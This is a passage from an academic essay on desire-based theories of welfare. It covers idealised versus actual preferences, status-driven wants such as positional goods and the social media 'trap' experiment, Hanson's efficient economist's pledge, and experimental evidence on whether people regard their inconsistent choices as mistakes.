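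Bykvist accepts that more information can remove conflicts of this kind when someone wants a thing only on condition that he will still want it when he has it. A bachelor who wants to marry on that condition might stop wanting to if he learned that he would dislike being married. More information need not remove conflicts between ideals, because a person who values honesty wants to be honest even in a future in which he has stopped caring about it. If he learned that a career in politics would make him indifferent to lying, he would have a new reason to avoid politics, but the liar he might have become could know all the same facts and feel no regret. One could define ideal preferences so that all of a person's possible selves must share them, for instance by requiring that they track what is objectively desirable, but the preferences would then add nothing to the objective standard.

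Bykvist solves this by giving up the second principle. To compare two lives, one should ask how strongly the person would favour each while living it, and ignore what she would think of the life she did not lead. In the example this means comparing 0 with 6, so B is better. She might sometimes wish she had A, but if that wish spoiled her life, her attitude to B as a whole would already reflect it.

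This gives a stable answer, because the comparison stays the same whichever life Nadia leads. It also implies that she should read the novel if she would favour her life as an egoist even slightly more than she now favours her life at the hospice. For the same reason, it implies that people should use Forrester's desire machine, which would make them want whatever happens. Bykvist partly avoids such cases by assuming that the desires in his examples have already passed any tests of rationality, autonomy and authenticity that a theory of welfare requires. But those tests still have to be specified.

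The solution also requires comparing how strongly two possible versions of a person favour their lives. Bykvist thinks this is no more mysterious than saying Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. But the comparison needs scores on a common scale. Paul, the artist who drifts into banking, scores his life 0.8 as an artist and 1 as a banker, but he may not favour the banker's life more strongly, because each scale depends on the values he holds at the time. A banker who cared only mildly about anything would still give his best option a 1.

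Voorhoeve responds to Paul's case by suggesting a different measure of welfare, at least for public purposes. It is a list of goods and conditions that people with different ideas of a good life could recognise as valuable. A government could use such a list without deciding whether Paul the artist or Paul the banker is the better judge, but for the same reason Paul could not use it to decide which of them to become.

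### Settling for something less than ideal

Perhaps idealisers ask for too much when they require perfect knowledge. They could instead imagine a person who learns a little at a time, decides what to look into next, and approves each change before it happens. Nadia might read about the novel, talk to people it had changed, and then decide not to read it. Each version of her would understand the next, so she would never have to defer to a self she didn't recognise.

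That largely answers the objection that the adviser is too unlike the person. It helps less with the problem of order, because Nadia might approve of different steps if she met different people first. A series of acceptable steps can also end somewhere she would have hated at the start. Paul became a banker without pressure or deception, and may well have approved of every step. One could let his earlier self reject the final result, but if people always had that power, children could veto most of what they later came to value.

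How far to follow such a path may depend on how settled a person's values already are. A student with no idea what she wants from life has a lot to gain from open-ended reflection and little to lose. If Nadia is sure that caring for dying people matters, she would risk losing a conviction that is important to her through a process she has no particular reason to trust. She could still reflect on questions she finds open, such as whether she would do more good by training as a nurse.

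Another reply is that the choice of procedure often makes no difference. The thirsty man at the river would refuse the water under any procedure in which he learned about the pollution. An idealiser could therefore count a want as unendorsed only if it would fail under every reasonable procedure, and leave the other cases open. People would still disagree about which procedures were reasonable, but this would matter only where the procedures led to different results.

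The reply is sound, but actualists already agree that the man should not drink. The case for idealisation depends on examples where all reasonable procedures give the same answer and actualism gives a different one. The best candidate so far is the rich man who grew up poor and still craves money he cannot use, but the procedures give the same answer about him only if his craving would fade under all of them. The watch buyer is a harder case, because reasonable procedures may give different answers about whether an ideal version of her would still desire status.

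Idealisers can also tolerate some vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald. Similarly, a person can be clearly better informed than she was, even if nobody can say how many years of thought would be enough. This answers the worry about endless checking well, but it helps less with the novel, because the hospice volunteer and the egoist are not neighbouring points on a scale. An idealiser may have to accept that there is no fact about which of their lives is better for Nadia. A few gaps like that need not defeat a theory of welfare, but a friend could not then settle the question by telling Nadia what she would want on reflection.

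Nadia can still consider what the egoist, the volunteer and her other possible selves would tell her, and decide which of them to listen to. The standard would then come from her, as desire theorists have always wanted. But it would be hard to say that she had chosen wrongly, except by the standards of another self whose advice she had declined. This is a problem because one of the main reasons for idealising desires was to explain how people can be wrong about their own good.

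## Wants driven by status

Different kinds of reflection may lead to different conclusions about whether an ideal version of the watch buyer would still want to be admired. Her colleagues can buy watches too, which further complicates her case. Suppose one of them, Marcus, is as keen to be noticed as she is and wants the same model.

### Two buyers

A *positional good* is one that people value for how it places them relative to others. A watch is positional if it impresses the owner's colleagues only while few of them have one. Health is mostly not positional, because people want to be well whether or not everyone else is.

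Suppose, with invented numbers, that the watch costs $5,000. If only one of them has it, that person gains status worth $6,000 to them, and the other suffers a loss of status as bad as losing $6,000. If both have it, or neither does, neither gains or loses status. The table shows the results in thousands of dollars, hers before his.

| | Marcus doesn't buy | Marcus buys |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't buy | 0, 0 | −6, +1 |
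| She buys | +1, −6 | −5, −5 |

If Marcus doesn't buy, she gains $1,000 by buying and nothing by holding back. If he does, she loses $5,000 by buying and $6,000 by holding back. Each of them does better to buy whatever the other does, but when both buy, each ends up $5,000 worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The cost-benefit analyst who counted her as $1,000 better off got the arithmetic right, because the watch costs $5,000 and is worth $6,000 to her whatever Marcus does. But the analyst would also count a $1,000 gain for Marcus, for a total gain of $2,000, even though the two purchases cost $10,000 and left both buyers' status unchanged.

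She might be unhappy about this because she disowns her want, meaning that she would rather not long for her colleagues' attention. Or she might not mind the want and simply dislike the contest. Her reaction to winning without competing would show which is true. If an aunt left her the watch and Marcus couldn't afford one, she would enjoy the glances either way, but she would be a little ashamed of enjoying them if she disowned the want. An agreement with Marcus that neither will buy the watch would end the contest, but it would not remove a longing she wishes she didn't have.

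Reflection might remove her longing. If she stopped caring about her standing, Marcus's watch would not make her worse off, and she could keep her $5,000. But standing can also bring things she would still want however much she reflected, such as a promotion from a boss who notices watches. She could then fully understand her motive and still be right to buy, unless Marcus agreed to hold back too.

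### Goods that people wish did not exist

The law professor Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Goods that people buy but wish did not exist*, argues that situations like this are everywhere. In his first example, a guest might most want a Saturday night party to be cancelled, but if it goes ahead she would rather attend than stay at home. Her absence might suggest that she dislikes the host, or her friends might grow closer without her. At the party she accepts a drink because refusing might make her look puritanical, although she would prefer that there was no alcohol. Sunstein suspects that many men feel the same way about ties, and many women about high heels.

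A person can also be her own audience. Someone might go to a protest mainly because staying at home would make it harder to think of herself as a person who cares. Sunstein calls this self-signalling. It could lead the watch buyer to keep buying watches even if nobody in the office ever noticed them.

These people are not weak-willed like the man who avoids the dentist. Given that the party is happening, the partygoer wants to be there, and she would not be grateful to a friend who locked her in her flat on Saturday night. There are also positional goods that people do not wish away. A driver may find a twenty-year-old car primitive only because she compares it with newer ones, but Sunstein doubts that she would easily wish everyone back into the old models now that she knows how good cars can be.

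Sunstein relies on an experiment that put prices on such preferences. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, recruited American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They asked each user three things:

1. How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else carries on?
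2. How much would you need if all the other participating students at your university had also been offered money to deactivate?
3. Would you want the accounts of all participating students, including your own, deactivated for four weeks, and how much would you pay or need to be paid for that?

To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that a computer would draw a random offer and that a selected student would get it only if it exceeded the minimum she had said she would accept. Overstating her minimum could therefore lose her an offer she wanted and would not raise the amount offered.

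| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if others are also paid to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would have everyone leave without being paid | 60% | 46% |

Students who did not use the platforms wanted them gone even more. They would have paid an average of $65 to have everyone else off TikTok and $39 for Instagram, though the Instagram sample included only 25 non-users. The researchers ran the same experiment on map apps to check whether students were just expressing a dislike of technology companies or of other people's phones. Users of map apps wanted them to stay.

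The second row of the table shows that students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok when most of their friends were leaving too. This is surprising, because they should have needed very little if they were on it only because their friends were. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some may have enjoyed the idea of being among the few still with access, which corresponds to the +1 that the watch buyer gets if Marcus holds back. If so, telling everyone that everyone else would rather leave would not be enough to get them to leave, because each would be tempted to stay after the others left.

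The evidence has some weaknesses. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who took part. The mass deactivation never happened, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university and the researchers did not manage that anywhere. Students in the Instagram study had, on average, put the chance of reaching that target at 45%. So nobody knows whether they would have been as pleased with the deactivation as they expected.

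It is also uncertain how much of this is about status. The researchers asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they were still on it. Fear of missing out was the most common answer, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok, but a third of the TikTok users mentioned addiction, which is a different problem. And someone who fears missing out may just want to know where her friends are meeting. A smaller survey, about luxury brands, is closer to the watch example. Of the people who owned something from a luxury brand, 44% said they would prefer a world without that brand, as did 69% of those who owned none. These questions were hypothetical, so respondents didn't have to give anything up.

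In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) explain how such a trap can grow. The first people to join a platform usually do so because they like it, since there is not yet much to miss. As it spreads, staying out becomes more unpleasant, and more of the people who join would rather it had never existed.

All this counts heavily against inferring people's welfare from what they individually use or buy, but much less against actualism. The students already preferred that everyone leave TikTok, and said so as soon as someone offered them the option, without first becoming calmer or better informed. An actualist can count both that preference and their wish to stay while others stay, without appealing to what an idealised student would want.

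### An adviser who takes wants as they are

Suppose the two colleagues ask an economist for help. In *Efficient economist's pledge*, Robin Hanson (2009) promised to suggest deals that would get his clients more of what they want, and not to slant his advice to benefit himself. He would accept their wants as they were and would not preach about what they should want unless they asked. When their actions conflicted with their words, he would mostly infer their wants from their actions.

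The pledge appears to suit the watch buyers well. Hanson would point out that if they both agreed not to buy, they would have equal status and save $5,000 each. He would not tell either of them that wanting to be noticed is shallow.

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, described a difficulty with the pledge on Econlib (2009). Hanson had long argued that people waste enormous sums on signalling, for example by buying medical care to show their families that they care. Under the pledge, he may advise people to signal less only if they ask for that help. People who signal wastefully will not ask, because asking spoils the signal, as it would if someone asked how to spend less on looking caring. The watch buyer would likewise have to tell Marcus that she was buying the watch to impress people.

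Caplan thought Hanson's only way out was the clause about inferring wants from actions, and that this clause gave Hanson "virtually unlimited wiggle room". The more clients praised health care and spent on it, he argued, the more confidently Hanson could conclude that they secretly wanted to spend less.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had promised to find deals that got people what they wanted, not to explain why the deals worked or make anyone face their self-deception. People often rely on experts without following their reasoning. He admitted that he had to worry about clients refusing a deal because accepting it would make them look bad. Clients might also approve deals that would hurt them, for the sake of the signal, but he could avoid suggesting those. When another reader asked whether he would infer from someone's support for minimum-wage laws that the person wanted to hurt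 minority teenagers, he said he would not treat a vote as strong evidence of that.

These replies answer part of the objection. An adviser could propose that the office ban expensive jewellery for security reasons, and both colleagues could vote for it without admitting anything. But the adviser would then be acting on a private theory of what the colleagues wanted, which they could not check and might indignantly deny. That is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the pledge. According to Caplan's *How Persuasive Is a Reputation for Consistent Advocacy of Efficiency?*, Hanson thinks economists need a reputation for neutrality before a distrustful public will listen to them. Caplan doubts that such a reputation persuades many people, and says Hanson offers no evidence from psychology that it does.

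Hanson gives another reason for taking wants as they are in *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that people are often too confused or inconsistent for their preferences to settle what is good. Hanson observes that when people negotiate over what to do, nobody volunteers that their own moral preferences are muddled and so deserve less weight. This is a fair point about how people bargain, but someone can insist on having her way and later be grateful to a friend who talked her out of it.

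### When approval is the status move

The watch buyer's reflection could itself be driven by status, rather than being a check on her status-driven desire. If she looked honestly at her motive, she would be embarrassed, and embarrassment is largely a worry about how one looks to other people. Perhaps she would give up the watch because wanting to show off is itself unimpressive, in which case she would still be seeking approval, but in a subtler way.

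Hanson's work on hidden motives gives this worry some support. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Why we have to lie to ourselves*, that the conscious mind is more like a press secretary than a president. Its job is to supply a respectable explanation for what a person does, because human groups punish people for bad motives as well as bad acts. For example, people say they study to learn, but the last year of college raises pay about three times as much as other years do, even though students don't learn more in it. Hanson concludes that students are mostly there to show that they are clever, conscientious and willing to conform.

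If the part of the mind that explains our motives works like a press secretary, then asking someone which of her wants she stands by will tend to produce the answer that makes her look good. Imagine a man who loves television quiz shows but decides, on reflection, that he would rather be a person who goes to the opera. He watches the quizzes alone, whereas he would mention the opera at dinner. A rule that counted only endorsed preferences would favour the opera, although that preference is probably driven more by status. Harsanyi would exclude a taste for opera that the man merely pretended to have, but this man may sincerely approve of opera, partly because he likes to see himself as someone who goes.

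Hanson (2003), in *The End of Hypocrisy?*, raised a similar problem years earlier. He wrote that people profess high ideals but follow them mainly under social pressure, and deceive themselves well enough not to notice the gap. He asked how far people might close it, whether they would do so by living up to their ideals or by lowering them, and whether either would be good. He left the last question open, and pointed out that some people's ideals include racial purity or uncompromising revenge. Someone who follows such ideals half-heartedly may do less harm than someone who follows them fully.

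He also noted that people tend to vote for their ideals, because a single vote has almost no effect on the voter's life except on how she sees herself. Asking someone what she would endorse on reflection is rather like asking her to vote, because she can endorse going to the opera without having to go.

An idealiser has some answers. Brandt's therapy excludes praise and scolding, which removes the live audience, though the person may still imagine one. The man could also consider, as part of his reflection, that his approval of opera is a bid for status, and see whether he still approved. Hanson infers motives that people would deny from how large numbers of them behave, and he says that the respectable motive usually plays some part too. His evidence is therefore a reason to be suspicious of endorsements in general, especially flattering ones, but it can't show that this man's love of opera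 is fake.

### Felt values and taught ones

If people's endorsements are suspect, one alternative is to trust their feelings. *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (Wentworth, 2025) defines a person's values as roughly whatever produces a feeling of yearning, or "yumminess", when she imagines it. It defines goodness as roughly whatever other people have told her she ought to value, such as sharing, tidiness and respect for authority. Many of those messages are useful, but some may be taught because they suit parents and teachers. When the messages conflict with a person's values, they mostly leave the yearning unchanged and add shame, as has happened to many gay men.

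Wentworth sides with the felt values but warns against acting on whatever appeals at the moment. Wentworth gives the example of Albert, an imaginary man who rejects everything he was taught, cheats whenever it suits him, and is then surprised that nobody trusts him. In Wentworth's view, the goodness people are taught is worth keeping where it helps them get what they value in the long run.

One reader of the post objected that it left out people who have made a social norm their own. For example, a twelve-year-old girl may be thrilled to imagine herself in a crop top and giant sweatpants. She got the idea from older girls and celebrities, but would be insulted to hear that she was copying them. Wentworth replied that the style is part of her values if the style itself triggers her yearning. If she mostly feels social anxiety or a yearning to be liked, the style is not one of her values, although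 being liked may be.

This reply helps with the watch example. If the buyer imagines wearing the watch on a long walk alone and feels nothing, she values the admiration rather than the watch, and Wentworth's test gives no reason to discount that. It also doesn't matter where a want came from, as long as she now feels drawn to its object. The test would exclude the want of someone who is drawn to neither the watch nor the admiration and is only anxious about being the only one without it. Some of the students who stayed on Instagram for fear of missing out may be in that position. Heathwood's restriction to what attracts people would treat them similarly, except that he would still count their aversion to being left out.

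Felt yearning is a flawed standard too. Another reader said that taking groceries to a sick friend is mostly annoying to think about, yet he considers helping sick friends one of his values. Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, pointed out that what people are taught is good can shape what they feel, as with communists who yearned for communism so much that they endured torture for it. He also asked about a sadist who loves hurting animals and has merely learned that it is wrong. Wentworth replied that the sadist would still have practical reasons to refrain, such as wanting to keep his friends, but accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, they should do it by their own values. Dai thinks either felt or taught values could be part of what he really values, and that he would need to do much more philosophy to find out which to keep.

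Carlsmith sometimes imagines an idealised self as a ghost that can leave the body, look over the whole world and report back. Human morality seems to have developed partly for signalling and coordinating with others. Dai had earlier asked Carlsmith whether the ghost inherits Carlsmith's desire for status and, if so, how that affects its thinking.

Carlsmith answered that the ghost starts out caring about status as much as he does, but can't get any of the usual kinds because it lives outside society. It could hope to impress imaginary peers or try to win status for the Joe it left behind. Carlsmith expected it to lose interest in Joe's status, since from far enough away Joe is one small creature among many. When giving advice, though, the ghost could take into account that the living Joe still wants status and has to get along with other people.

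Dai did not find this persuasive. He asked why he should imagine his idealised self as detached in that way, and remained unsure how idealisation should handle status. His doubt seems justified. The ghost loses interest in status because Carlsmith has imagined it alone, where it cannot gain any. If he had imagined a society of ghosts who reflected together and knew one another's conclusions, they might have competed to be the most detached. The watch buyer's desire might fade in the solitary ghost but remain strong in one that lived among others, and neither result would show that the desire had been a mistake.

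### Origins and effects

There are still good reasons to discount some status wants. The buyer may be wrong about what the watch will do for her, as people are when they expect luxury goods to win them friends. Or she may be ashamed of wanting attention, and her shame would count against the want. But neither reason is specific to status, since someone can also be wrong about what vitamins will do for them or ashamed of wanting a cigarette.

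The origin of a want does not by itself look like a good reason to dismiss it. Sunstein mentions people who give blood or money partly because it would look bad not to, and who may be glad on reflection that everyone feels this pressure, because everyone benefits. Their motive is much the same as the watch buyer's, so if it made her want worthless, it would make theirs worthless too.

The cases do differ in their effects on other people. When the watch buyer buys and Marcus doesn't, she gains $1,000 and he loses $6,000. That is a strong reason for the two of them to make an agreement, or for a government to tax watches, but it is no reason to deny that she gained.

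Discounting status wants would make it harder to object to their effects. Marcus loses $6,000 only because he minds being outranked, which is also a status want. If such wants counted for nothing, her purchase would not hurt him, and the whole loss would be the $5,000 she wasted. The total in the table would still be −5, but it would no longer include any loss to Marcus. The students who would pay to be rid of a platform they don't use would probably lose much of their complaint in the same way.

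Wanting to rank above someone is harder to defend than wanting to be admired. If she wants admiration, Marcus's loss is only a side effect. But if she wants to rank above him, a thief who stole his watch would please her as much as a bonus that paid for hers. Harsanyi would presumably exclude this want from social utility, along with envy, but that would not show that satisfying it did her no good.

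## What experiments and economics say about mistaken choices

The watch buyer, Nadia and Asha are invented, so what they would want after reflection is guesswork. Economists have watched real people reconsider their choices, though mostly about gambles rather than marriages or careers. Gambles are useful for studying this because there are clear rules for choosing consistently among them. Someone can break a rule, see that they have broken it, and decide whether to change the choice or drop the rule.

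### Savage changes his mind

In May 1952, over lunch at a conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and between Gambles 3 and 4. The table shows each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
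| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. These preferences broke the sure-thing principle, a rule of his own theory of rational choice, under which people should ignore any outcome that will be the same whichever option they pick. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in both gambles of each pair, and without those tickets the two choices are identical.

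Allais had described the gambles by their overall odds, so Savage had compared an 11% chance of $500,000 with a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Once he laid them out as lottery tickets, he preferred Gamble 3, the 11% chance, and said he had corrected an error. He admitted that he still felt drawn to his first answer.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, ask what mistake Savage made when he first chose between Allais's gambles. He had looked at the same gambles under two descriptions and approved of the preference he formed under the second. He had not misread the odds, reasoned badly or lost his self-control. Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the extra seems trifling, but then realises he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. Savage took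 the temptation to be the mistake, but he did not explain why. The man could instead conclude that he is usually too careful about small sums.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether Savage's argument would persuade other people. In their 1974 experiment, which Dietrich and colleagues describe, 59% of the 29 participants made the same pair of choices as Savage had at lunch. These people then read Savage's argument, attributed to a "Dr S", while the others read a defence of Allais, attributed to a "Dr A". Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive.

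The original test had a tiny sample and used imaginary money, but economists have since repeated it with 147 students who were choosing for real money. The share who broke the rule was about four in ten both before and after they read an argument, because 32 students started following the rule and 33 stopped. Nearly half therefore switched after reading a single argument, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each had a settled underlying preference.

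### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to obey, without presenting any arguments. Coloured circles stood for unknown gambles with prizes of up to $30. The computer would apply any rule a participant selected. For example, if a student selected the rule "if A beats B and B beats C, choose A over C", and then picked A over B and B over C, the computer would pick A over C for her.

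Students selected each of six standard rules about 85% of the time. They selected the opposite rules, such as one that would pick C over A, only about 10% of the time, so they were not just agreeing to whatever the researchers showed them.

The students then answered 33 questions about gambles, many of which had led people into mistakes in earlier studies. Students who had selected a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, the researchers showed each student every conflict between a rule she had selected and her choices. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing, and any of these decisions could determine her pay.

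Students changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. These percentages varied widely between rules.

| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep preferring A to B when a third option disappears | 78% | 2% | 19% |
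| If A beats B and B beats C, choose A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a part that two gambles share, whatever it is | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep preferring A to B when each is mixed with the same third gamble | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Choose the gamble with the better chance of every larger prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The fourth rule is the closest to Savage's principle, but only 22 of the conflicts involved it. The last result is odd, because that rule was the most popular at the start and there is no obvious reason to break it. Students may not have understood how it applied to their choices. Some may also have been tired, although the main experiment provides only weak evidence of that.

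Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half the violations were mistakes by the students' own standards. Their shorter online experiment, which tested only the fifth rule on 500 people, was less reassuring. When people's choices broke the rule, they changed the choices 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. Far fewer people had selected the *opposite* rule, which makes no sense, but when their choices broke it, they were just as likely to change the choices (31%) and about as likely to drop the rule (22%).

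People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. So some people may have changed their choices because they deferred to the rule, not because they understood it. That matters less for the first three rules in the table, which students in the laboratory overwhelmingly sided with.

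### Coming back three weeks later

If people endorse a preference, it should last beyond a single laboratory session. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tested this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make imaginary investments for retirement, and 237 of them returned two to four weeks later to do it again. The researchers explicitly draw on philosophers such as Railton, and assume that a reconsidered choice is closer to what a person would want after full deliberation and without errors in thinking.

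Each student saw the same investments described in several ways, such as a two-stage decision tree or a single list of final odds. When her answers differed, she was shown both on the computer and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. The researchers also asked this about pairs of answers that already agreed, to check that people were not changing their answers just because they were asked.

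Students who came twice made 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs consistent by revising them, but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. Over the two sessions, in which they had several chances to revise, the share of possible inconsistencies they committed fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Circular choices, with A over B, B over C and C over A, fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%.

Under one rule, a person should make the same choice at a later stage whether or not she got there by turning down a safe investment. Students broke this rule about as often at the end (14.2% of the time) as at the start (13.9%). Perhaps some of them really do care about what they have given up, in which case the theory is wrong about them.

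Of the students who revised a choice, 45.7% said that they had made a mistake, while 38.4% said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both replies as support for the rules because, they argue, the second group had come to understand their preferences better. That may be true, but the questions could equally well have created a new preference.

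Reconsidering made each student's choices within a session much more consistent, but it only slightly increased agreement between the two sessions. Students made the same choice in both sessions 68.1% of the time before reconsidering and 72.2% after. Many faced different sums of money the second time, but even among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%.

All this evidence comes from students and online volunteers choosing among artificial gambles. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 testing whether people regard such violations as mistakes. It seems safe to say that people often disown a plain inconsistency once they see it. It is much less clear whether they then arrive at a preference they held all along.

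### Paying to be stopped

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes restrict their own future choices, which is better evidence of what they stand by than a survey answer. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. A randomly chosen group received an app that let them set daily time limits on other apps, such as Facebook and Instagram, with each limit taking effect the next day. Over 12 weeks, these users cut their time on social media and similar apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they would give up about $4 to keep the limits for three weeks.

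The researchers also paid some users to cut down for a few weeks. These users kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. The researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

The users who set limits wanted to restrain only themselves and didn't need anyone else to act, unlike the students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok together. They had a second-order desire, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and they acted on it.

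The 31% is less direct evidence than the 16%. It comes from an economic model that assumes what people want in advance is the right standard, and counts any extra pull they feel with the phone in their hand as temptation. That assumption is plausible for someone who pays for a limit and keeps it, but less plausible for someone who sets a limit in a brief moment of resolve and then finds that a friend wants to talk.

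### Which choices to believe

An economist who wants to infer welfare from choices has to decide what to do when the choices conflict. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, gives the example of Norah, who is asked to choose between an apple and a chocolate bar to eat in a week's time. She picks the apple. A week later, when she can have either at once, she picks the chocolate bar. In the experiment behind the example, between 62% and 82% of the people who had chosen a healthy snack in advance switched when the time came.

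The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule in 2009. Under this rule, one option is better for a person than another only if she sometimes chooses it over the other and never chooses the other when both are available. Features of the situation that should not matter to welfare, such as how a menu presents the options, do not count as part of an option. If Norah picked the apple under every condition, the apple would be better for her. But she picks each snack once, so the rule does not rank them.

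The rule never overrules anyone, but it becomes less useful as the evidence grows. The more often an economist observes Norah choosing, the more likely Norah is to have picked each snack at least once. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the economist to discard suspect choices before applying the rule. The reason for discarding a choice must come from psychology or neuroscience, not from the choice itself. It could be evidence that the person was not paying attention, misused information or forecast badly.

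If research showed that having chocolate within reach stops people from thinking, the economist could discard Norah's second choice and rely on her first, the apple. But the first choice is also suspect, because on Monday she could not know how hungry she would be. Discarding both would leave the economist with no evidence of which is better for her.

Ferreira would ask Norah, on the principle that an economist should rely only on *confirmed* choices, which are those that people say they would want themselves to make again at the time of the evaluation. If Norah says in the third week that she would want herself to pick the chocolate, the chocolate is better for her by her current judgement. An earlier survey, also led by Benjamin, suggests that asking would often make a difference. It gave 929 people imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to take a job with more sleep and less pay, and asked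 both what they would choose and what they would want themselves to choose. The two answers differed 28% of the time.

The proposal handles the second piece of toast, because people can say whether they would have it again even if they have never thought about their desire for it. It also avoids any need to imagine a perfectly informed adviser. Its main weakness is that it relies on what people say. Ferreira accepts that self-reports can be dishonest or depend on the question's wording, and that people may answer differently at different times. Norah might confirm a preference for the apple to a nutritionist and for the chocolate to a friend. If Hanson is right that people explain themselves like press secretaries, she will give the nutritionist the answer that makes her look better.

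### The mug and the poisoned wine

Some preferences are inconsistent for reasons other than temptation or inattention. People randomly given a coffee mug usually want more money to sell it than other people would pay to buy one. Economists call this the endowment effect. Suppose a man would refuse $5 for his mug, but would have taken the $5 if he had been offered a choice between the two. Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not determine whether the mug or the $5 is better for him.

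The economist David Friedman thinks the endowment effect evolved before there were police or courts, when people could keep their property by fighting harder for it than for what belonged to others, much as animals defend a territory. If so, a man clings to his mug because such clinging helped his distant ancestors reproduce, not because it serves him. In *Should Irrational Preferences Count*, Friedman asks whether economists should still take the preference as given when they judge institutions.

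Friedman gives an example in which A puts cyanide in B's wine while B is looking away. Someone asks B whether he wants to drink what is in the glass, and he says yes. Nobody would conclude that it is good for him to drink it.

The comparison gives less reason to discount the mug owner's preference than it seems to. B does not know what is in the glass and would refuse it if he did. The mug's owner knows everything about his mug, and he could read Friedman's account of the endowment effect and still feel that the mug was his and that $5 was not enough. The origin of this feeling no more discredits it than evolution discredits people's love for their children. A better reason for doubt is that he might be embarrassed to learn that his answer depended on whether he happened to be given a mug, though we would have to ask him to find out.

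### Is there a rational person underneath?

Economists who want to correct people's mistakes often write as if each person had consistent true preferences hidden by errors. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that psychology does not support this picture. They imagine Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria if the cake is at the front and fruit if the fruit is, and a counterpart of Joe with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. Economists tend to assume that the counterpart would choose the same thing wherever the cake was. But knowing all about cake and fruit does not determine which he wants, so he too might find whichever is at the front more appealing, without making any error that could be corrected.

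Dietrich and colleagues add that finding an inconsistency does not show which preference to correct. If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, reversing any one of the three choices would make them consistent. Benjamin's students resolved this by ranking the options themselves, but an official correcting their choices for them would have had to guess which one to change.

In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) argues that a modest form of idealisation survives this objection and several others. He separates two standards that critics often treat as one. *Ideal* preferences are those a person would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers, a standard he calls untenable. *Informed* preferences are those she can form from accurate information and considered judgement. They may be incomplete and even partly inconsistent,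 and how much she must know can depend on who she is and what she is choosing.

This definition suggests an answer to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden. Someone may be *able to form* a preference that she does not already have. The students who said that the experiment had changed what they wanted would be a problem for a theory that people already have true preferences waiting to be uncovered, but they could still have formed informed preferences. Savage, too, could have formed his preference for Gamble 3 only after the lunch.

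Joe's case is harder. If he knows all about the cake and the fruit and still chooses by their position, he has an informed preference for cake on some days and for fruit on others. A theory that tolerates some inconsistency can accept both preferences, but then it can't determine which snack is better for him. Perhaps neither is, which would be a sensible conclusion about a snack. But default settings can have a similar effect on how much people save for retirement, where the difference is worth a great deal.

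Hausman and McPherson treat preferences only as evidence of welfare, so nobody has to find Joe's true preference. His choices are weak evidence about which snack is better for him, because they vary with something that doesn't change how either snack would affect him. Similarly, a student who picks a gamble with worse chances of every larger prize has shown that she judges gambles poorly, at least when they are described that way. An economist can give such choices less weight and rely more on choices that people make with experience and good feedback. But Hausman and McPherson need some independent idea of what is good for Joe, even a rough one, before they can say when he judges it well.

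### Who may correct a mistake

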